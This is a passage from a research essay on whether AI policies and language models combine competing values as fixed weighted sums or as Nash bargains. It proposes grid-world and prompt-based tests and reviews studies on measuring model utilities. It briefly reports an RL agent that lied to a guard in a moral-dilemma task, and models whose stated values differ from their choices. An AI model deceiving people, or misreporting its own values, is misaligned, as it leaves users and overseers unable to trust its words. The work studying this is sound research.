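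Training with Nash bargaining does not make the finished policy a bargainer. The method applies bargaining to small changes in the parameters, and the disagreement point moves with every change, so it never maximises a product of final results. Navon and colleagues prove that it converges to a point where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. Training on a fixed weighted sum with those weights could stop at the same point. In the robot experiment, each task also has its own episodes, so the finished policy never has to trade one task off against another. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies the same idea to combining parts of a model, where the bargaining is also over parameters.

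### A design for policies with unknown rules

Mini and colleagues studied a maze policy whose rule nobody had chosen, but their regression used only distances. Ecoffet and Lehman varied the stakes and the options, but they had programmed the rules themselves. A full test would vary the stakes and the options for a policy whose rule nobody had chosen.

Malerba and Mannion's environment is a good starting point. An agent has 30 steps to collect coloured items on an 8×8 grid. An experimenter could group the items into three sites, equally far from the agent and far enough apart that it can reach only one. If each item is worth half a unit, a site with 14 red and 7 green items is X, one with 11 of each is Y, and one with 7 red and 14 green is Z. An agent that reaches no site in time gets a default parcel, which is empty at first and is the experimenter's candidate for the disagreement point.

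The first step is to train controls with known rules on a wide range of menus:

- For a fixed weighted sum, reward each colour at a constant rate.
- For the Nash solution, show the agent its running totals and the parcel, and reward it at the end of each episode with the product of its gains over the parcel.
- For a sum that renormalises for each menu, divide each colour's total by the best total available in that episode, then add.
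- For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, use the smallest of those shares as the reward. (Malerba and Mannion's "target utilities" already have this form, with a target amount for each objective in place of the best available total. Equal targets give max-min.)
- Add Nash voting and variance voting as decoys.

The coin-flip tests need a control that follows the ex ante Nash rule. The experimenter could build one by training a separate estimate of each value's expected total and having the agent pick the option with the largest product of expected gains. Maximising the product of average totals over all episodes would not work, because a single bargain over every episode leads to fixed weights.

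These estimates have to reflect that neither value alone will control the next choice. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's tasks, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Standard Q-learning assumes the best possible next action, so the utilitarian estimate was calculated as if the agent would push the man afterwards. The agent often told the lie and then didn't push him, which is bad under both theories. Basing the estimates on the action the agent would actually take next almost eliminated the problem.

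Each control needs several training runs, preferably ten or more. Each trained network should count as one observation, because thousands of episodes with the same network show only what one run produced. Someone who doesn't know which control is which should then use the tests to identify each control's rule on new menus, because tests that fail on the controls won't reveal the rule of an unknown policy.

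Next, the experimenter trains the policies on an ordinary summed reward, using only menus on which the rules agree. Training should cover several scales for the green reward, such as ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, each with and without separate normalisation, and each combination should have several runs. Training should also include gambles over a single colour, so that the policy learns how gambles work and the experimenter can later measure its utility for each colour.

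The experimenter then freezes each policy and makes five kinds of change:

- Distances: Move one site a step further away, leaving enough time to reach it. If the choice changes, nearness affects the values' influence, as it seemed to in the maze, and the remaining tests need equal distances. Then let the agent collect items one at a time and vary the number of steps that each colour costs.
- Quantities: Double the green items at every site.
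- Options: Add a site worth V = (14, 0), first closed and then open. Separately, offer (10, 0), (0, 10) and the poor compromise (4, 4).
- The no-action outcome: Put six red items in the parcel, which makes the fallback (3, 0), and tell the agent before it sets off.
- Past gains: Start some episodes with red items already collected and everything else the same. A sum of linear utilities ignores them, while a max-min agent turns to green. A sum with diminishing returns would also turn to green, so this result needs the measured utilities to interpret it.

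The table lists the results that would count against each rule. It assumes equal weights, linear utilities and no randomising, and takes the parcel as the fallback for the Nash solution.

| Rule | Results that count against it |
|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Splits its steps evenly whatever the colours cost; picks Y on the first menu and Q on the second; moves from Y to X when the parcel improves |
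| Nash solution | Leaves Y when green doubles; moves from Y to X or Z when V opens; rejects (4, 4); keeps Y when the parcel improves |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Leaves Y when green doubles; keeps Y when V opens |
| Max-min | Keeps Y when green doubles |
| Sum that renormalises for each menu | Leaves Y when green doubles; keeps Y when V opens; picks (4, 4) |
| Nash voting | Picks Y or (4, 4), which neither value likes best |

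Real policies will probably have unequal weights, which move most of the switching points. The experimenter should therefore estimate the weights from half of the menus and use them to predict choices on the other half. The parcel test also needs a version with finely divisible amounts, to detect a response as weak as the human bargainers' was.

Some policies may fit none of the rules. A network that has learned a separate reaction to each type of menu could follow one rule on familiar menus and no consistent rule on new ones. Training runs with the same reward might also produce policies that choose differently, with some picking P from the second menu and others picking Q. That would be direct evidence that the summed reward did not determine how the policies combine their values.

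## Running the tests on language models

In the grid-world experiment, the experimenter chose the two rewards. A language model comes already trained, so the experimenter has to guess which values it might have and infer their utilities from its choices. The stakes are also only described. The model reads that a reply will upset someone, but nobody is upset, so its choice depends partly on how it understands the description. A company usually hosts the model, so the experimenter can't retrain copies of it to follow known rules and use them as controls.

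Instructions can partly replace retraining. The experimenter can tell the model to pick the option with the largest sum, or the largest product, of two listed scores. Someone who hasn't seen the instruction then tries to identify the rule from the model's answers, as with the trained controls.

### A prompt about honesty and comfort

Suppose a user has written a novel with 28 faults and asks for feedback. The model has to choose which of several replies to send. For each one, the prompt gives the number of faults it would point out and the number of calm days the user would have over the next four weeks. If each fault and each calm day is worth half a unit of utility, this is the first menu:

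- X points out 14 faults and leaves 7 calm days.
- Y points out 11 faults and leaves 11 calm days.
- Z points out 7 faults and leaves 14 calm days.

If the model doesn't choose, the user gets an automatic reply that mentions no faults and leaves no calm days. This outcome is the candidate disagreement point. The experimenter then runs six steps, each starting from this menu so that only one thing changes at a time.

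1. Measure each value alone. Keep the calm days at 11 and offer pairs of replies that differ only in the number of faults. Then offer a sure 14 faults against an even chance of 7 or 28. A model with linear utility takes the gamble, which averages 17.5, while a model with logarithmic utility is indifferent. Do the same for calm days.
2. Check that the measurements are stable. Change the order of the options, their labels and the wording, and repeat the questions on another day.
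3. Change the scale. First give the calm time in hours (168, 264 and 336), which leaves the stakes alone. Then go back to days and double them.
4. Change the options. Add V, a reply that points out all 28 faults and leaves no calm days, first as a reply that the system can't send and then as one that it can.
5. Offer a lottery. N is a coin flip between a reply with 18 faults and 2 calm days and one with 2 faults and 18 calm days. The alternatives are P+, with 19 faults and 3 calm days, and Q+, with 3 faults and 19 calm days.
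6. Change the fallback. Let the automatic reply point out six faults.

The table gives each rule's choice, assuming equal weights, no randomising and, except in the last column, linear utilities.

| Prompt | Fixed weighted sum | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Sum renormalised for each menu | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First menu | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Calm time in hours | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
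| Calm days doubled | Z | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| V added | V | Y | X | Z | Y |
| N, P+ and Q+ | P+ or Q+ | N | N | P+ or Q+ | P+ or Q+ |
| Automatic reply lists six faults | Y | X | Y | X | Y |

The hours prompt also tests for reliance on surface patterns. With time in days, Y has 11 faults and 11 days, and a model might pick it because the two numbers match. Giving the time as 264 hours removes the match.

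In the last row, X wins only narrowly under the Nash solution, so the experimenter should add a finer menu. Every reply on it should point out more than eight faults, and the faults and calm days for each reply should add up to 20. If the automatic reply points out eight faults instead of none, a Nash bargainer switches from the reply that points out 10 faults to the one that points out 14.

Some models may pick X from the first menu because their training strongly favours honesty. The experimenter can then add calm days to Y and Z until the choice changes. If no number of calm days changes the choice, the model seems to put honesty first, and there is no trade-off to study.

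### Finding the point of indifference

Choice rates alone are a poor measure of how much a model values something. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had language models recommend one of two matched products, one of which carried a sales message such as "Recommended by audio experts." They raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, until the model chose it only half the time. Products with any of six types of message won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price rise needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the type.

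The same method works for honesty and comfort. The experimenter can add calm days to one reply until the model chooses it half the time. However, a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent if the experimenter alternates the order, because it will also choose each reply half the time. Buecheler and colleagues excluded one small model from their comparisons because its choices depended mainly on position. The experimenter therefore has to check the choice rates in each order before averaging them.

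### How well the first step works

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure language models' utilities. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders.

They then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the probability of preferring x to y:

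P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

This method infers the distances between utilities from how consistently the model chooses, not from gambles, so they may not be the cardinal utilities that the tests require. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by also asking about lotteries, and found that the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models. That is encouraging, but the remaining error has to be small compared with the differences between the options, and on the first menu Y's total is less than 5% above those of X and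 Z.

They also estimated exchange rates between goods, such as lives saved in different countries. Each outcome was a quantity N of one good, and a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b often fitted the utilities very well. GPT-4o's exchange rate, for example, was about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. These exchange rates don't test how a model combines values, because no outcome contained two goods.

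The shape of the curve matters for the tests. If a model's utilities for faults and calm days are also logarithmic, an equal-weighted adder matches the Nash column of the table when the calm days double and when V appears. Only the lottery and fallback tests then distinguish it from a Nash bargainer.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) criticises the forced choice by comparing GPT-4o's answers on two scales. A four-point scale, which forced GPT-4o to favour one country's lives over another's, produced a ranking of countries. When a five-point scale included "No preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

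This doesn't make the forced choices meaningless. A model that was only breaking ties would save the larger number of people whenever the numbers differed, so tie-breaking wouldn't easily explain a rate of ten to one. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to give neutral answers to sensitive questions. But if the answer format can make a preference appear or disappear, the experimenter should allow a neutral answer in some prompts and check whether the trade-offs stay the same.

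In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence against treating the numbers as cardinal. They gave six models a description of a user and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels: the most the user would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between two offers. If the user would pay up to $300 for one flight and $250 for another, the answer to the second question should imply a difference of $50. They found large and persistent disagreements between the two kinds of answer, even after averaging repeated responses. These were judgements about a user's preferences, so the models' own utilities might be more consistent. Still, an experimenter who measures utilities with one kind of question shouldn't assume that they hold for another.

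Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether measured utilities predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

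Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the high-ranked version 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could write better, since versions written after an appeal for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons. One possible explanation is that the models didn't treat the sponsor's promise as real. In any case, a rule that fits a model's choices between described outcomes may not govern how the model works on a task.

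Forced choices give stable rankings in large models, but the distances between utilities are less reliable, and the tests for bargaining depend on those distances.

### Wording

Rewording a choice can change a model's answer more than any of the tests is likely to. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two versions of a vote, 20 times each. In both versions, people who choose option A survive, and those who choose option B die if too few others choose it. The first version emphasised the individual's survival, and 4.3% of responses were B. The second emphasised that everyone would survive if most people chose B, and 68.8% of responses were B. The effect varied widely, from 0% to 100% in the Mistral family but only from 25% to 35% in the DeepSeek family.

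This is evidence only about stability, because the study doesn't measure or vary separate values. It also used only one pair of prompts, and they aren't quite equivalent, since the second leaves out what happens if exactly half choose B. The best choice depends on what other people do, so mentioning that everyone could survive may have led the models to predict that more people would choose B, without changing how much they valued anyone's survival.

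The models also gave an invalid answer or no answer in 6% of trials with the first wording and 10% with the second. In a test that pits honesty against comfort, refusals could remove the hardest conflicts from the data, so the experimenter should report refusals for every prompt.

Newer or larger models may not solve the problem. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) measured how often models chose a premium product after a cue about either pleasure or practicality. Among four Qwen 3 models and three Gemma 3 models, larger models weren't consistently less affected by the cue, and two of the Qwen models were more affected when allowed to reason first. This is also evidence about stability, and it suggests that even mentioning the user's feelings could increase comfort's influence on a model's choice, as a nearby doughnut increased a shard's influence.

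The experimenter should write several versions of every prompt, keep the emotional language the same across conditions, and treat each version as one observation, just as each trained network is one observation in the grid world.

### Adding an option to a list

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, published in October 2026, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested for option-set dependence in Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and made 299,463 calls to the model. The main tasks were sorting bank customers' messages and other requests by purpose. For each text, they compared the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong label before and after adding a third label.

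Every type of added label, even one from an unrelated subject that received at most 0.1% of the probability, moved the odds by more than the usual variation between identical calls. The typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even split into 55:45 or 63:37. With 255 labels, the typical shift was about 1, enough to turn an even split into 73:27.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the correct label's probability only from 0.656 to 0.640. Under Luce's condition, it should have dropped to about 0.49, because the paraphrase would compete as a separate option. Jev therefore mostly treated the two wordings as one option. But the paraphrase took only about a third of their combined probability, although it meant the same as the original.

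These results concern Luce's condition on choice probabilities. They are evidence only about stability, because each text had a correct label and the task involved no conflict between values. They also give a baseline for the fourth step. If adding V moves a language model from Y to X, the experimenter needs to know how often adding an unrelated option does the same.

The order of the options can make the problem worse. Adding a label similar to the wrong one moved Jev's log-odds by 0.18 when the new label came first on the list and by 0.10 when it came last. If the experimenter puts V at the top of the menu, X, Y and Z all move down a place, and a preference for certain positions could look like a response to V. Rajput and colleagues avoided this by using all six orders of their three labels. Doing the same with four replies would take 24 orders.

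They also found that adding labels barely changed Jev's scores when it answered a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but its accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. This format could help measure one value at a time. It would be a mistake to use it in the fourth step, because it could also hide the effect of V on a Kalai–Smorodinsky bargainer or a renormalising adder.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes decoy tests for attraction and compromise effects on models that imitate particular people. The aim was to predict those people's choices, so the tests don't bear on how a model combines its own values. The tests used new product descriptions that the models couldn't have seen in training. Other decoy tests on language models should also use new descriptions, since a model may otherwise repeat a textbook result.

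### Conflicts between values

Studies that make models trade one thing for another come closer to testing the rule. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked several Anthropic models what they would like to talk about. Each model then toured a virtual building with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After the tour, the model could go where it liked. In later runs, the experimenters attached costs and rewards to its choices.

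Stated preferences and behaviour were reliably correlated, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. This is evidence that the preferences were stable, but in a second experiment, changes to a prompt that preserved its meaning altered the models' answers to a questionnaire about well-being. The costs and rewards could bear on aggregation, because they set a favourite topic against something else, but the experiment tested whether one coherent ordering of preferences explained the choices. Both a fixed weighted sum and a bargain could produce choices that fit such an ordering.

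In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied four goals: the language model's own payoff, another player's payoff, equality between the two payoffs, and the environment. They estimated the weight of each goal from 15 choice tasks, ten established and five new, and again from three games about shared resources. The weights from the choice tasks didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games, although a model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

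The method also allows for short-sighted planning, random lapses and a habit of repeating the last action. A player who contributes little to a common fund might care little about others or might fail to look ahead, so the method estimates both possibilities together. Any test of bargaining would benefit from the same precaution.

Abels and colleagues also varied the size of the environmental stakes, the change that distinguishes a linear sum from the Nash solution. But they assumed that the model adds its goals with fixed weights, so their results can't show whether it does. Refitting the same choices with a Nash product, and comparing how well the two versions predict new scenarios, would test how the model combines its goals.

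*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) makes the same assumption when it fits a theory of polite speech to language models' replies. In this theory, a speaker gives weight to being informative, to being kind, and to how the listener will judge that balance. These weights are close to what an experimenter would want to know about how a model balances honesty and comfort, but the theory assumes that the speaker adds the weighted goals together.

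Language models have also done the budget-splitting task. The version in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) has 25 rounds, in which a model divides 100 points between itself and another agent at changing exchange rates. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, now an old model, had an average consistency score above 0.997 out of 1 in a 2023 budget experiment. It also cites later work in which assigning the model an expert role substantially reduced consistency.

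A score near 1 means that some stable utility function fits the choices. That function could be a sum or a product, so the score is evidence only of stability. How the model divides its points at each exchange rate would be evidence of how it combines the utilities if the experimenter had measured them separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the classical theory assumes an explicit set of affordable options, whereas these tests use a prompt instead. A separate question should therefore check that the model understands what its points can buy.

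### Scoring outcomes

An experimenter might try to identify a model's rule by checking whether its choices maximise total welfare or a Nash product. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores choices this way in 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models chose the action that maximised the two players' total welfare 61% of the time.

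The benchmark uses three measures of welfare: the sum of the players' payoffs, the smaller payoff, and the product of their gains over each player's worst payoff. The three measures agree on the best outcome in 90% of the scenarios. For example, suppose two states each get 3 if both limit their weapons and 1 if neither does. If only one limits them, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Mutual limits have the largest sum (6), the largest minimum (3) and the largest product (9), so choosing to limit isn't evidence for one rule over the others.

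The measures disagree only in some versions of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. In one version, each player gets 3 if both give way. If only one does, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if neither does, both get 0. The sum is 6 whether one or both give way, but the product is 9 if both do and 5 if only one does.

A score based on the outcome doesn't show why the model chose its action. The model chooses only one player's action, so its choice depends on what it expects the other player to do. A model that cared only about its own player might still agree to limits if it expected the other player to copy it. To study aggregation, the experimenter could make the model an arbitrator who chooses both actions, and set the payoffs so that the sum and the product favour different outcomes. With payoffs of (3, 3), (1, 7) and (7, 1), the sum favours either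 unequal outcome and the product favours the equal one. The result would show how the model weighs two people's interests when it decides for both, which may differ from how it weighs its own values.

### Sums that look like products

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities with an exponential function. Since exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b), adding logits multiplies the corresponding probabilities.

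Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, build a theory of a network's parts on this fact. They treat each part as a probability distribution P_i over outcomes. Adding the parts' logits with weights β_i gives a combined distribution proportional to

P_1^β_1 · P_2^β_2 · ... · P_n^β_n.

This has the same form as a Nash product with bargaining weights and a disagreement point of zero. Suppose one part of a model favours honesty, another favours comfort, and both have a weight of ½:

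| Reply | Honesty part | Comfort part | Average of the probabilities | Added logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

Y would be the least likely reply if the model averaged the two probabilities, but adding the logits makes it the most likely, which makes the result look like a compromise between the parts.

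Whether this counts as a sum or a bargain depends on which numbers are the utilities. Lee and colleagues use the logarithm of each part's probability, because training rewards a model for giving high log-probability to its data. That choice makes the combined model a weighted sum, while using the probabilities themselves would make it a Nash bargainer. This is the ambiguity between logarithms and products again, so finding an addition inside the network doesn't show which description is right. The experimenter still has to measure the utilities with gambles.

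Lee and colleagues also prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, adding the parts' logits can leave every part better off than acting alone. They measure how well off a part is by the log-probability it assigns to the results. The parts can't all gain if there are only two outcomes, or if the model averages their probabilities. An arrangement that benefits every part isn't proof of a bargain, because addition can also produce one.

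### Asking the model

The experimenter could also ask the model how it weighs honesty against comfort, but its answer isn't evidence of how it actually weighs them. Models learn from a lot of human writing about balancing values, so "I try to balance both" would be a natural answer from an adder, a bargainer or a model that always puts honesty first.

Models' statements about their values can also conflict with their choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite several studies in which models endorsed one position and acted on another. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing some countries' people more than others, even though its forced choices imply that it does. Tagliabue and Dung found better agreement between statements and choices, but their models were reporting which topics they liked. Describing how several preferences combine is harder, and a model that reports its likes accurately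 could still do it badly.

A self-report can still suggest a hypothesis. If a model writes that it picks the reply with the highest product of honesty and comfort, it should pick Y after V appears and choose the coin flip over P+ and Q+. The experimenter should ask for the explanation in a separate session, because a model that has just described a rule may follow it for the rest of the conversation.
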